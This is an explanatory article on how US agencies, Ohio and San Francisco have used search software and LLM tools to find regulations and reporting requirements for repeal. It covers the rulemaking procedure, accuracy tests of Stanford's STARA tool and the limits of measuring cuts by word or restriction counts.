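# Using AI to review and repeal government regulations: the US pilots, their errors and their oversight

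## How a regulation is repealed and what the software is asked to judge

A regulation, or rule, is a binding requirement that a government agency issues under authority granted by a legislature. In the United States, regulations cover matters such as the permitted level of a pollutant in drinking water, the hours a truck driver may work and the form a farmer uses to apply for a loan. Since 2020, US federal agencies, states and cities have used software to search for rules to repeal. Since 2025, several have used large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that are trained on text and respond to written instructions. The model receives a rule, and often the law it was issued under, and produces an assessment of whether the rule should be repealed.

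The Code of Federal Regulations, which contains the federal rules in force, ran to 190,627 pages in 244 volumes at the end of 2023. That was still the latest official count in April 2026, according to *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026), an annual survey from a think tank that favours deregulation. Someone reading for 2,000 hours a year, at three minutes a page, would need nearly five years to read the code once.

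The Code of Federal Regulations has grown by 168% since 1975, when it had 71,224 pages. Advocates of AI review often measure its growth from 1950 instead. *Husted introduces bill leveraging AI to increase efficiency within federal code* (2025), from Sen. Jon Husted's office, compares today's code with about 10,000 pages in that year. The 1950 count is a less reliable baseline because 46 of the 47 volumes behind it appear to have been supplements. A table from the Office of the Federal Register (2023) lists 9,745 pages for 1950 but 23,454 for the 1949 edition.

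Length alone does not show that text is obsolete, and a short rule can cost more than a long one. The better argument for review is that most rules have no expiry date and Congress rarely strikes them down. By Crews's count, agencies have issued 107,650 final rules since 1996, when Congress gave itself a fast procedure for striking rules down, and Congress has used that procedure 42 times. The procedure applies only to recent rules, so removing older ones falls mainly to the agencies, whose staff have other work to do.

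### From statute to section

An agency can make rules only under an enabling statute, a law in which Congress gives it power to regulate a subject. Some enabling statutes grant a general power, and others order the agency to solve a particular problem, sometimes by a set date. The agency then writes a regulation and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The operative text then goes into the Code of Federal Regulations, which has 50 subject titles, divided into parts and then into numbered sections. Most review tools judge one section at a time, although a single regulation usually spans several. One section may hold the definitions, another the requirement and a third the exemptions.

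The agency also publishes a preamble with each rule. According to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013), the preamble should set out the problem the rule addresses, the facts and data the agency relied on, its legal authority, its answers to major criticisms and its reasons for rejecting the alternatives. The preamble appears in the Federal Register but not in the code. A person or program working only from the code therefore has the rule's requirements but usually not the reasons for them.

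Agencies also issue guidance documents, which state how they interpret or apply the law. These do not themselves bind the public, and an agency can generally withdraw them without going through the procedure described below.

### The steps of a repeal

Removing a regulation takes the same procedure as making one. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, as the National Archives publishes it, defines "rule making" as the process for "formulating, amending, or repealing a rule". A repeal is therefore legally a new rule that removes an old one. The ordinary procedure is called notice and comment.

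Agency staff begin a repeal by drafting a proposal that identifies the text they want to remove, cites their authority for removing it and gives reasons. If the proposal has large economic effects or raises important policy issues, it goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews rules. OIRA ordinarily has 90 days to review it, with one possible extension of 30 days, according to the *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme (EELP).

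The agency then publishes the proposal and takes comments from anyone. The act sets no minimum comment period, but agencies usually allow 30 to 60 days, and sometimes 180 or more for a complex proposal. The agency must base its conclusion on the evidence and arguments in the record, not on the number of supporters and opponents. One letter from an engineer who shows that an apparently obsolete rule still governs equipment in use can therefore outweigh a thousand form letters.

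After considering the comments, the agency may drop the repeal, change it, or publish it as a final rule with a preamble that answers the significant comments. The agency sends a significant rule back to OIRA before publishing the final version. Final rules normally take effect no sooner than 30 days after publication, but the act, in the National Archives text, exempts a rule that "relieves a restriction", as many repeals do. People harmed by the repeal may then sue. Courts examine a repeal as closely as a new rule, according to *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021), written for the Congressional Research Service. They also expect the agency to give good reasons for changing its policy.

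One shorter route is the direct final rule, which an agency can use when it considers a repeal routine or uncontroversial. The rule takes effect on a stated date without a separate proposal unless someone files a significant adverse comment. The agency must then withdraw the rule, and can either start again with an ordinary proposal or give up. This route suits the repeal of a section about a programme that Congress closed years ago. If the agency has misjudged a repeal, though, the safeguard depends on an outsider noticing before the rule takes effect.

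An agency can also skip notice and comment for "good cause", when the procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Courts read that exception narrowly. Rules about grants, benefits and contracts are exempt from the procedure. The federal health department had long taken comments on such rules voluntarily but stopped in 2025 (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, 2026, *2025 Regulatory Year in Review*).

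In October 2025 Jeffrey Clark, then the acting head of OIRA, widened these shortcuts. His memo urged agencies to invoke good cause when they are convinced that a rule is unlawful and have a reasonable chance of winning the point in court, according to The Regulatory Review's *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process* (2025). Some legal scholars question whether that is lawful or wise. The memo also cut the maximum White House review from 120 days, the figure Dobkin and colleagues give, to 28 days for repeals that rest on a factual record and 14 days for rules that an agency considers "facially unlawful". The label that a reviewer attaches to a rule now affects how many people see the repeal before it takes effect, because "unlawful" can mean a two-week review and no comment period, whereas "outdated" gives an agency no such grounds for skipping public comment.

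States follow broadly similar steps under their own administrative procedure acts, with different deadlines and exemptions. In many states, a committee of legislators also reviews rules.

### Four questions inside one

"Should this rule go?" runs together four questions, and each calls for different evidence:

- Does a statute order the agency to have the rule? If so, the rule is statutorily required.
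- Does a statute permit the rule without ordering it? If so, the rule is statutorily authorised.
- Does the rule's purpose still hold?
- Is the rule worth what it costs?

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a 1985 statute provides that a product safety agency "may set safety standards for portable heaters". In 1990 the agency issues a rule requiring every portable heater to switch off within five seconds of tipping over. In the rule's preamble, the agency reports that fallen heaters were starting 400 house fires a year and that carpet began to scorch after eight seconds.

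No statute requires this rule. The word "may" left the agency free to set no standard. If Congress had written "shall", the agency would have had to set some standard, but the five seconds would still have been its choice.

The rule is nevertheless authorised, because the statute allows safety standards for portable heaters and a cut-off time is one. A rule about the price of heaters would not be authorised. Harder cases depend on legislative intent, meaning what the legislature wanted the statute to achieve, as shown by its text, structure and history.

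The statute and the section don't show whether the rule is still needed. If every heater now on sale has a sensor that cuts the power at once, and would have one without the rule, then the rule does nothing. But if manufacturers fit the switch only because they must, the rule is keeping the number of fires low, and a reviewer who looked only at recent fire statistics would wrongly conclude that it was no longer needed.

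Judging whether the rule is worth its cost requires figures. If the switch adds $2 to each of five million heaters a year, the rule costs $10 million a year. If it prevents 300 fires a year with an average loss of $100,000, it saves $30 million, three times its cost. If it prevents only 50, it saves $5 million, half its cost, though counting the injuries avoided could change the result. The figures might also show that a cheaper switch with a seven-second delay works nearly as well, which would be a reason to amend the rule rather than delete it.

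On the favourable numbers, the heater rule is lawful and worth keeping, though no statute requires it. Officials could still repeal it, because "may" leaves the choice to them, but they would need a reason to do with fires, switches or money. The finding that no statute requires the rule is not a reason to repeal it. It shows only that officials have a choice, which makes it a sensible way to sort a code before the real assessment begins. Some requirements are useless but can't be dropped by the agency. For example, if a statute requires an annual report that nobody reads, the agency has to keep producing it until the legislature changes the law.

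### What *Loper Bright* changed

Of the four questions, authority is the one where the law changed most recently. For forty years judges followed *Chevron* (1984), which required them to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if that reading was permissible, even if they would have read the statute differently. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide the best reading themselves. They may still consider the agency's view, which can be especially useful when the agency adopted it around the time the statute passed and has kept to it since.

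Rules that rest on a strained reading of a statute are now easier to overturn. Early results suggest that the government wins about 50% of disputes over what a statute means, compared with about 70% under *Chevron*, according to Dobkin and colleagues. The figure covers only disputes that someone thought worth taking to court, so it does not imply that half of all rules lack a legal basis.

The decision did not cancel existing rules, and the Court stated that earlier rulings upholding particular agency actions under *Chevron* remain good law. Congress may still leave choices to an agency, for instance by using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A court must then determine the limits of that discretion and check that the agency reasoned properly within them. The Supreme Court framed the test as "Does the statute authorize the challenged agency action?", and the heater rule passes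 it. Under the decision, a rule is not unlawful merely because no statute requires it.

A program that relied on the words "shall" and "may" to separate what a statute requires from what it authorises would get two of the Court's own examples wrong. One statute refers to a "substantial safety hazard" at nuclear facilities, as defined by regulations that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission "shall promulgate". The Commission must define the term, but it can choose much of the definition's content. Another statute directs the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate power plants if its head finds this "appropriate and necessary". The duty arises only after that finding, so a reviewer has to know whether anyone has made it.

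In April 2025 a presidential memorandum argued that recent Supreme Court decisions gave agencies grounds to repeal certain rules immediately, without public comment. Even if that argument holds for a rule that exceeds its statute, it doesn't apply to one that the statute allows but doesn't require. *Loper Bright* also applies to repeals, so an agency that repeals a rule because it now thinks the statute forbids it can expect judges to test that reading independently.

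### How an LLM review works

A typical review has four steps. First, software fetches the current text of a section and, in more careful designs, the statute that authorizes it. Finding the right statute takes some work because agencies usually cite their authority once for a whole part of the code, and may list several laws, including a general grant of power that could cover almost any rule. Second, the software puts these texts in a prompt, the written instruction to the model, along with the criteria officials have chosen. Third, the model returns a verdict, such as keep, amend or delete, with a short explanation and ideally the statutory words that support it. Finally, agency staff accept or reject the results. SweetREX, a tool at the US housing department, follows this general pattern. The repeal procedure starts only after the review.

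Sen. Jon Husted's bill divides the work the same way. His office describes a tool that makes no automatic cuts and refers old or repetitive language to the agency that issued it, where experts decide what to do. Software is useful for the first pass because it can apply the same criteria to every section of a code within days. An LLM can also recognise that two sections impose the same duty in different words, which a keyword search cannot do.

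The outcome depends heavily on which of the four questions the prompt contains. Suppose the model is told to review the heater rule and mark for deletion any section that no statute requires. It correctly reads "may" to mean that the rule is not required, and marks it for deletion. The fault lies in the instruction. Adding the question of whether the rule's purpose still holds would improve the prompt, but the model would then need the preamble and some current evidence about heaters. Without them, it can only guess from its training data.

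A review can fail in two ways. In a wrong deletion, the agency repeals a rule, or marks it for repeal, when the law requires the rule or its purpose still holds. In a missed deletion, the agency keeps a rule that is obsolete, duplicated or without legal basis. Staff who catch a wrong deletion early lose only some time. If nobody catches it, the public may lose a protection, and the agency may lose in court or have to conduct a new rulemaking to restore the text. The harm from a missed deletion is harder to notice. A company might file a form every year that no official reads, or a small firm might pay a lawyer to work out which of two overlapping rules applies. Anyone may petition an agency to repeal a rule, but few people will do so over one useless form.

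Even an accurate tool will wrongly mark many sections for repeal when most of a code is sound. Suppose 1,000 of a code's 10,000 sections should be repealed, and the tool judges 95% of each group correctly. It marks 950 of the 1,000 and misses 50, but it also marks 450 of the 9,000 sound sections, so about a third of its 1,400 marks are mistakes. Officials who approved the list in bulk would repeal those 450 sound sections too. They could instruct the tool to keep any section it is unsure about, which would spare some of the 450 but leave more sections in the code that should be repealed.

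## Search tools at the US health department and in Ohio

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the state of Ohio began using software to search their legal codes in 2019 and 2020 respectively, before LLMs were in general use. HHS started with a pilot. Both looked mainly for obsolete text, such as a reference to a section that no longer exists or the rules of a lottery game that nobody plays, which is easier to find than a rule whose costs exceed its benefits. In both places, people decided what to do with each result.

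### The health department's clean-up

Some of the department's early searches were close to keyword searches. Eric Hargan, then deputy secretary, had a consultant scan all the department's regulations for outmoded terms such as "telegram" and "telegraph", according to GovCIO Media's *EHR Interoperability and Emerging Tech in Focus at HHS*. HHS's proposed rule *Securing Updated and Necessary Statutory Evaluations Timely* (2020) gives the results of the 2019 pilot. The software found nearly 300 citations of sections that no longer existed and more than 50 requirements to submit paper documents in triplicate or quadruplicate. It also found that 85% of the department's pre-1990 regulations had never been edited.

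Software can easily find broken citations without interpreting the sections involved. It can list every section number that a code cites, compare the list with the sections in force and report any number without a match. Repairing a citation takes some understanding, because the agency may have moved the cited section, repealed it or mistyped its number.

HHS made the first batch of repairs in November 2020 through a final rule, *Regulatory Clean Up Initiative* (2020). The software had highlighted "candidate" provisions that might be out of date, and the department's subject experts had checked them. Most of the repairs replaced an old section number with a new one, and others deleted text. For example, HHS deleted a line in the cheese standards that made low-sodium cheddar subject to a section the Food and Drug Administration had revoked in 1996, along with a matching line about Colby. It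 also removed two whole sections, one because it concerned the procedure for putting a drug on a list that was removed in 1996, and the other because it referred to a section the agency had removed in 1988.

A rule can still apply even if it cites a section that no longer exists. The National Health Service Corps supplies health workers to areas that are short of them, and the sites where they work must treat people at or below the poverty line free or for a nominal charge. The section imposing that duty defined the poverty line by citing another agency's guidelines, but the cited section no longer existed. HHS substituted its own current guidelines and kept the duty. A tool that marked for deletion every section with a broken citation would have marked this one.

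HHS counted nearly 100 corrected citations, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Tool Will Examine Health Rules for Errors, Inconsistencies* (2020), while the pilot had reported nearly 300 as broken. The gap can't be read as an error rate because HHS described the rule as covering only a portion of the results. The other 200 or so may have been false alarms, harder repairs or work left for later. HHS did not state in the rule how many candidates its experts had rejected, so an outsider can't work out the tool's precision, the share of flagged items that were rightly flagged. Its recall, the share of all broken citations that it found, would be harder to establish because someone would have to search part of the code by hand.

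HHS published the corrections without taking comments, relying on the good-cause exception. It argued that comments were unnecessary because the changes had no substantive effect. It also classed the rule as not significant, so the White House did not review it. This seems a reasonable way to save time when correcting a hundred section numbers. HHS pointed out that agencies often find small repairs impractical unless they can bundle them into one rule.

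But the shortcut left HHS to find its own mistakes. A month later it published *Regulatory Clean Up Initiative; Correction* (2020), with eight numbered corrections to the clean-up rule, including fixes to incomplete instructions, misnumbered footnotes and a missing explanation. HHS missed at least one error. The rules for Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of Medicare, had cited a nonexistent § 422.858. HHS gave the right reference, § 422.1088, in the clean-up rule's preamble, but in the instruction that changed the code it inserted § 423.1088, which belongs to the separate rules for prescription drug cover. In its December notice HHS corrected a different typing error in the explanation of this change but left the wrong number in the instruction.

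Nothing suggests that the software caused the new error, and the practical harm is probably small. But the new error is harder to find than the old one because § 423.1088 exists, so a search for citations to nonexistent sections would miss it.

### Sharkey's objection

The clean-up was the first published federal rule to draw on AI, according to law professor Catherine Sharkey's *AI for Retrospective Review* (2021). Lawyers usually hold that software has to meet the requirements of the Administrative Procedure Act only if it determines an agency's decision, not if it supports one. Sharkey rejects this distinction, arguing that agencies can shield their software from disclosure and from the courts by pointing to a "human in the loop". She proposes more public participation, including notice and comment, when AI drives a review.

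HHS's experts made the final decision on each candidate. They had much less influence over which provisions became candidates, and an expert who reads only flagged provisions never considers the rest. But agencies have always had to choose which rules to look at first, and staff rarely publish their reasons. Comments on a list of misnumbered cheese standards would also have taken more effort than they were worth. Sharkey's argument applies more strongly to the searches that HHS said it wanted to do next. In the same rule, HHS looked forward to software that would pick out regulations that were "ineffective, insufficient, or excessively burdensome". Unlike a check for whether a cited section exists, such a search requires someone to define "excessively burdensome" first, and that definition would settle much of the review in advance.

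Sharkey returned to the subject in a 2023 report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, an independent agency that advises other agencies on procedure. She interviewed nearly 50 people, including agency officials and industry representatives, according to NYU Law (2023). The Conference used her report in a formal recommendation that July.

### From broken citations to automatic expiry

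Twelve days before it published the clean-up rule, HHS had reported the pilot's findings in a much broader proposal and used them to argue for it. The proposal would create a deletion default, meaning that most of the department's regulations would expire unless staff assessed them on a schedule. A regulation would normally have ten years from its issue or last review, and older ones would have until two calendar years after the year the new rule took effect.

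The pilot gave only weak support to that proposal. The 85% figure shows that nobody had changed the text of most old regulations, but a definition or safety limit that was right the first time would not need changing. Nearly 300 broken citations show poor upkeep, but most of the citations HHS later repaired were in rules it wanted to keep.

HHS had better evidence that its staff were not reviewing old rules. According to an academic count it cited, the department had planned 83 reviews in 2012 and completed 33 of them by the end of August 2013. An internal analysis from 2019 had found that staff put off this upkeep as "rainy day activities". HHS concluded that only a deadline with consequences would change their habits, and estimated that a handful of employees could do the reviews. The pilot gives reason to doubt that estimate. Staff who had left references uncorrected for twenty years would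 have to assess most of a very large body of rules within a few years, and any rule they failed to reach would lapse even if it was still needed.

HHS issued the final version in January 2021, then postponed its effective date while a legal challenge was pending (HHS, *Securing Updated and Necessary Statutory Evaluations Timely; Administrative Delay of Effective Date*).

### RegExplorer in Ohio

Ohio's project covered a whole state code and ran longer. Jon Husted, then lieutenant governor and now the senator behind the federal bill on AI review, led it through the Common Sense Initiative, a state office that reviews business regulations. In February 2020 the office began using RegExplorer, a tool built by the consulting firm Deloitte. According to Chow's *Ohio Using AI To Help Trim Government Regulations*, the state capped the cost at $1.2 million and expected to spend less.

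The tool covered the state's statutes, in the Ohio Revised Code, and its agencies' rules, in the Ohio Administrative Code. The Business Journal's *Ohio Will Analyze Regulations with New AI Tool* described a plan for the tool to compare and link these texts so that analysts would have less to read, and put the number of regulations at 240,000. Staff uploaded the regulations and prompted the tool to find outdated and duplicative sections, according to Axios' *Ohio uses AI to eliminate unnecessary words in state administrative code*. A small team in Husted's office then read the flagged passages and sent recommendations to experts at the agencies. The agencies could make many of the changes themselves, but some needed the legislature's consent, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Ohio Is Using AI to Cut Red Tape. DOGE Should, Too* (2024).

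The staff found thousands of pages of rules for lottery games that nobody had played in decades. They found building and fire codes that repeated so much of the national standards that readers struggled to see where Ohio's requirements differed. They also found many rules that made people deal with the state in person or by post. Donaldson's *Artificial intelligence axing outdated terms in Ohio regulatory code* mentions references to telegraphs and cassette tapes.

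These findings need different fixes. The state can delete the lottery rules without changing anyone's obligations, once someone has checked that no unpaid prize depends on them. Cutting a repeated passage from the building code also leaves builders' obligations unchanged, provided the national standard still applies, and it makes local differences easier to see. A rule that requires people to appear in person may have a sound purpose, such as checking identity, and the useful fix is usually to add an online option, which is harder than flagging the passage.

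### Words, hours and dollars

Axios reported that Husted's office credited the AI-aided review with removing 2.2 million words by the end of 2023. Husted put the whole code at about 17.4 million words, which would make the cut about 13%. In December 2024 he told Donaldson the code had "something like 15 million" words, which is consistent with a cut of that size. But that same month, the Foundation for American Innovation reported that the initiative had "identified" 2 million words and 900 rules as unnecessary, and had eliminated 600,000 words from the building code. It is unclear from the published accounts how much of the identified text the agencies had repealed.

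By then, Ohio was aiming to cut five million words, nearly a third of the code, by mid-2025. Husted (2025), in *AI Can Be a Force for Deregulation*, wrote in March that the state was "on track". The legislature's final progress report that autumn counted restrictions instead of words, so it does not show whether Ohio met the target.

Husted also estimated that correcting the outdated provisions would save $44 million and 58,000 hours of state employees' time over ten years. Spread evenly, that is 5,800 hours a year, or roughly the work of three full-time employees. The $44 million works out to about $760 per hour saved, so most of it must come from something other than staff time, but the published accounts do not give a breakdown. The project may still have been good value, because even a tenth of the estimated saving, $4.4 million, would exceed the $1.2 million cap on the tool's cost. That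 cap presumably excludes the time staff spent checking the tool's results.

Husted exaggerated when he said that no one person could read the code. By his own estimate it would take 21 weeks, which one determined employee could manage by reading about 240 words a minute for eight hours every day. But that employee couldn't remember 17 million words well enough to notice that a passage on page 40,000 repeats one on page 900, and the software helps most with comparisons of that kind.

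### The 30% law

Ohio law first required agencies to list their regulatory restrictions, according to the Buckeye Institute's *Ohio A Model for Regulatory Reform* (2023), a brief from a think tank that supports the cuts. Senate Bill 9, in force from June 2022, then required agencies to reduce the number of restrictions by 10% by mid-2023, 20% by mid-2024 and 30% by mid-2025. Agencies also had to remove two existing restrictions for each new one.

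Ohio law defines a restriction as any use of six listed words or phrases, including "shall" and "must". In *Regulatory Restrictions Inventory Summation Report*, Larry Wolpert (2022) counted 155,233 restrictions in 9,944 rules. Wolpert was then director of the Joint Committee on Agency Rule Review, the panel of legislators that checks Ohio's rules. Agencies had labelled 81,865 restrictions as required by state law and 32,297 as required by federal law, with some in both groups. They attributed 64,305 to their general power to write rules.

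If those labels were reliable, they would show where an agency was free to cut. The table compares Wolpert's figures with the reductions that six agencies reported in *S.B. 9* (2024), the Joint Committee on Agency Rule Review's collection of their progress reports. Some agencies had since corrected their starting counts, so each percentage is calculated from the agency's own later baseline.

| Agency | Restrictions in 2022 | Written under general authority | Reduction by June 2024 |
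|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Aging | 1,842 | 16 | 45.7% |
| Developmental Disabilities | 2,828 | 59 | 58.9% |
| Agriculture | 7,571 | 4,576 | 31.0% |
| Workers' Compensation | 8,290 | 4,510 | 27.8% |
| Environmental Protection | 26,123 | 3,798 | 15.5% |
| Development | 992 | 953 | 10.4% |

How departments labelled their restrictions did not predict how many they would cut. The Department of Aging removed almost half of its restrictions after describing nearly all of them as required by state law. The Department of Development reported that it could not cut any further without removing provisions vital to its programmes, although it had described nearly all of its restrictions as discretionary.

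Aging's report offers part of an explanation. Of the 363 restrictions the department removed in the year to June 2024, 101 repeated duties found in other rules or in statutes. An agency can delete the repetition even when the duty is compulsory, because the duty remains in the other text. Aging removed another 234 as no longer useful, which is harder to reconcile with a legal requirement to have them. The agencies may also have applied the labels differently. Ohio's Medicaid department reported that neither state nor federal law required any of its 6,260 restrictions, although Medicaid is a joint federal and state programme.

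Some of the methods that agencies reported reduce the count without removing any duties. Agriculture replaced some of its own text with references to federal or national standards. Farmers bound by those standards still have to meet them, and now also have to find the document that contains them. The Ohio Environmental Protection Agency rewrote rules to match federal ones, because federally equivalent rules are exempt from the count. This may help companies that operate in several states, but the count would fall whether or not it helped anyone.

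Development was the most open about the measure's weakness, telling the committee that it could reach 30% just by replacing the listed words with synonyms. For example, "The operator shall test the alarm monthly and shall record the result" counts as two restrictions, while "The operator is responsible for testing the alarm monthly and recording the result" counts as none. Development also complained that the count included definitions and instructions to the department itself. It promised to look for a solution with the committee before rewording anything.

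In October 2025 the committee announced that 26 of the 28 agencies had reached the 30% target, according to the Ohio House's *Agencies Submit Third Year Regulatory Reduction Reports* (2025). Of the other two, one had missed the target and one had not kept an accurate inventory. The announcement doesn't name them, but its lists of successful agencies omit only Environmental Protection and Veterans Services. It lists Development among the agencies that reached 30% during 2024, but doesn't explain how Development got there from the 10.4% it had reported that September.

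Now that the deadline for the cuts has passed, the Ohio Revised Code's *Total permitted regulatory restrictions* caps the number of restrictions statewide from July 2025. The cap is the original inventory minus the required cuts, or about 109,000 on Wolpert's figures. The governor vetoed several changes to the reduction law in 2025, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *H.B. 96 Final Analysis*.

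Counting words has a different bias. A long lottery rule that binds nobody counts for more than a one-line safety requirement. Deleting an exemption also counts as a reduction, even though it makes the code stricter. Word counts still have some merit, because people have to search a code before they can obey it, and a shorter code takes less searching. A word count is also harder to reduce by swapping synonyms. Neither measure shows whether the state removed the right text, and an official with a percentage to reach has little reason to spend time on a short rule that may be costing small firms a great deal.

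### How much of the cut was AI's doing

Husted told Axios that he could not have done the work without AI, but eight of the agencies' September 2024 reports on their cuts, including those from the six agencies in the table, do not mention AI. They describe work by lawyers and programme staff, scheduled five-year reviews and consultation with affected groups. The Department of Administrative Services also says that it tracked its progress in Teams.

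The two accounts can both be true. The reports count restrictions, whereas Husted was counting words, and a long description of a discontinued lottery game can contain few restrictive words such as "shall". An agency might also have acted on RegExplorer's flags without mentioning where they came from. But the 2022 law obliged agencies to make large cuts with or without software, so the whole reduction can't be credited to the tool. Measuring the tool's contribution would require a list of the deleted passages showing who or what first found each one.

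The best reason to credit the software is that the outdated rules and citations had survived for so long. Husted described the review to Donaldson as "work that nobody was doing", and the decades-old lottery rules and the HHS citations that had been broken since the 1980s support his claim. Staff could have found any of them without AI, but they hadn't looked because reading a whole code for outdated text is slow and nobody's job depended on it. A tool that produces a short list makes such a review practical, even if it misses a good deal.

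The larger gap in the evidence is how often deletions were wrong. Ohio's officials reported words, hours and dollars, but the published accounts contain no figure for how many flags the staff rejected or how many deleted provisions an agency later had to restore. Mistakes may well have been rare, since much of the text was plainly obsolete, agency experts saw the recommendations, and the committee of legislators reviews every proposed repeal. The Ohio Environmental Protection Agency reported that its rulemakings take 780 days on average, partly because it consults so widely, which gives people time to object. Those checks work best when a deletion affects someone who is paying attention. If a repeal removed a duty that protected people who had never heard of it, the loss might show up only years later, and the repeal would still count as a success when measured by words removed.

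## San Francisco's review of required reports and the accuracy of its search tool

HHS and Ohio published no figures on how often their software was wrong. San Francisco's review is better documented because Stanford University's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab), which built the search tool, also tested it. The city used the tool, called the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), to list every written report that local law requires a city department to produce. In July 2026 the city's elected Board of Supervisors repealed or changed many of those requirements.

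The city's code and resolutions contain about 16 million words, nearly as many as Ohio's code. Before the project, staff could search them only by keyword, according to *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge*, a RegLab policy brief by Surani, Gailmard and colleagues (2025).

### How STARA searches a code

*What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) describes how STARA cuts a legal code into its smallest numbered units, then joins short ones and splits long ones to make pieces of about 1,000 words. In the developers' trials, pieces under 100 words often gave the model too little context, and it struggled with pieces over 2,000 words.

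Splitting a legal code into pieces can separate a requirement from the words that explain it. One item in a federal statute begins "Any efficiencies or cost savings achieved" and mentions transfers to "the Corporation", but on its own it does not require anyone to do anything. STARA attaches the start of the sentence, which requires the President to send Congress a reorganisation plan covering the listed items. It also attaches the definition of "Corporation" (the US International Development Finance Corporation), the headings above the item and any later clause that qualifies it.

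The user then describes what to look for and can supply examples. An LLM turns this description into detailed criteria, and a keyword filter narrows the code to a few thousand candidate provisions. The user can switch the filter off and pay for the model to read everything. The model, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3, checks each candidate separately against the criteria. It explains why it accepted or rejected each one, so a lawyer can check doubtful answers against the text.

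### Accuracy on three existing lists

Surani and colleagues tested STARA on three searches that people had already attempted. They measured recall as the share of the existing list that STARA found, after removing entries that had expired or did not belong. They measured precision by manually checking a random sample of 50 results from each search.

| Search | On the existing list | Newly found | Precision | Recall |
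|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sections requiring reports to Congress | 1,449 | 5,365 | 96% | 99.5% |
| Federal criminal provisions | 1,469 | 514 | 98% | 99.8% |
| San Francisco commissions | 111 | 33 | 94% | 100% |

The precision figures are approximate because the samples were small. For commissions, 47 of the 50 sampled results were correct (94%), which is consistent with a true rate from about 83% to 99%. The recall figures show that STARA found nearly everything people had already found, but it may have missed provisions that they also missed. The existing list of crimes came from a search for common phrases, and STARA's filter also uses keywords, so both could miss an oddly worded provision.

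Much of the precision came from the attached context. When the researchers gave the same model the raw text of criminal provisions, its recall was 99%, but its precision was only 58%. Better instructions raised precision to 76%, and adding the missing beginnings and ends of sentences raised it to 96%. The researchers suspect the model could easily spot text that looked like a crime but had trouble telling crimes from civil penalties.

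They also asked the model to state what each law prohibited, how serious the offence was and what the penalty was. STARA was much worse at this than at finding laws. Even with all the context attached, it gave a complete and correct answer for only 76% of the sampled provisions.

On the same search, Google's Gemini Deep Research found 14% of the known crimes, Westlaw's legal survey tool found 7% and OpenAI's Deep Research found 4%. Those were early-2025 products, and models have improved greatly since, so the results are a poor guide to how current tools would rank. They show the advantage of checking a code provision by provision when the user needs a complete list, whereas most research tools gather and summarise a selection of documents.

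STARA searched the city's code and resolutions for commissions in 20 minutes, using 86 cents' worth of computing. The researchers estimated that the same search would take a person 8.5 to 13 hours and cost about $3,000. They based this on a trial in which two city employees spent about two hours searching part of the code and found 21 and 30 of the 35 commissions known to be in that part. The 86 cents does not cover the time lawyers spend checking the results and merging duplicates, which STARA does not do automatically. In an earlier version of their paper, the researchers reported 2,305 federal criminal provisions, a count that included duplicates, and later corrected the figure to 1,983.

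### Rechecking the apparent errors

A later benchmark, LaborBench, uses questions about state unemployment insurance law. Its reference answers come from a comparison of state laws that US Department of Labor lawyers take more than six months to compile. Hariri and Ho (2025) found in *AI for Statutory Simplification* that the best general model they tested, a version of Gemini, answered 68% of the questions correctly. They judged this far below what promoters of automated code simplification had promised.

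*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) then tested STARA on 1,647 yes-or-no questions from the benchmark. STARA scored 83%, compared with 64% for Lexis+ AI and 58% for Westlaw's tool. In 181 cases, STARA answered yes where the department had answered no. The researchers read the law behind each case and found that STARA was right in 135.

The department's lawyers had missed, for example, that West Virginia lets officials recover overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits. STARA misclassified a Michigan law on sharing information about food stamps as a power to deduct money. Correcting the reference answers raised STARA's accuracy to 92% and its precision from 76% to 94%.

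The corrected score is not directly comparable with the other tools' scores. RegLab researchers were checking their own lab's system, and they did not review all the apparent errors of its competitors. They also did not recheck questions that both STARA and the department had answered no. But a full review would not have closed the gap with Lexis+ AI. It had only 97 apparent false positives, and even if all of them had been right, its accuracy would have risen only to about 70%. Westlaw's tool had 596 apparent false positives. The researchers checked 47 of them and found that five were right.

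Some of STARA's remaining errors matter more for repeal work than its overall score suggests, because a tool used to clean up a code needs to distinguish expired text from text still in force. Of the 181 disputed answers, 44 were errors of reasoning, and many of those involved expired text that was still in a code. For example, STARA reported that Michigan used a benefit formula that applied only to benefit years beginning before October 2000. The instructions were partly at fault, since the question had not specified whether expired provisions should count.

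STARA also missed 69 provisions that the department had listed. About a third of these misses came from two questions. States' wording on those questions varied so much that the keyword filter sometimes removed the right provision before it reached the model. In other cases, the rule was in a state's regulations, but STARA had searched only the state's statutes.

### How the city sorted 528 reports

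STARA found 528 required reports in San Francisco's laws, according to *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (San Francisco City Attorney's Office, 2025). The office put the number in 2000 at roughly 177. Comparing the two figures somewhat overstates the growth because, as the RegLab brief acknowledges, the earlier count omits requirements the city has since deleted, though known cases are rare. None of the published tests covered STARA's search for these reports, so the best guide to its accuracy is its performance on federal reports and city commissions.

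The office set aside 40 of the 528 reports because they were in the city charter or tied to a voter-approved measure, or because the city had already removed them or was revising them. It then asked departments which of the other 488 they no longer produced, which they could merge into another report and which were no longer useful. After consulting them, it proposed deleting 140 and modifying 34, usually by merging reports or requiring them less often. It proposed no changes to the remaining 314, which included reports on bond spending, recently created reports and those that already had an end date.

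Some of the deletions were easy to justify. The director of public works had to report every two years on zones for newspaper racks, although the city had removed all the racks. Another provision required a single report, due by December 2018, on naming an airport terminal after Harvey Milk (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, *Various Codes*, bill as introduced). Rafael Mandelman, the president of the Board of Supervisors and the bill's sponsor, pointed out that staff who skip even a pointless report are technically breaking the law, according to Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site.

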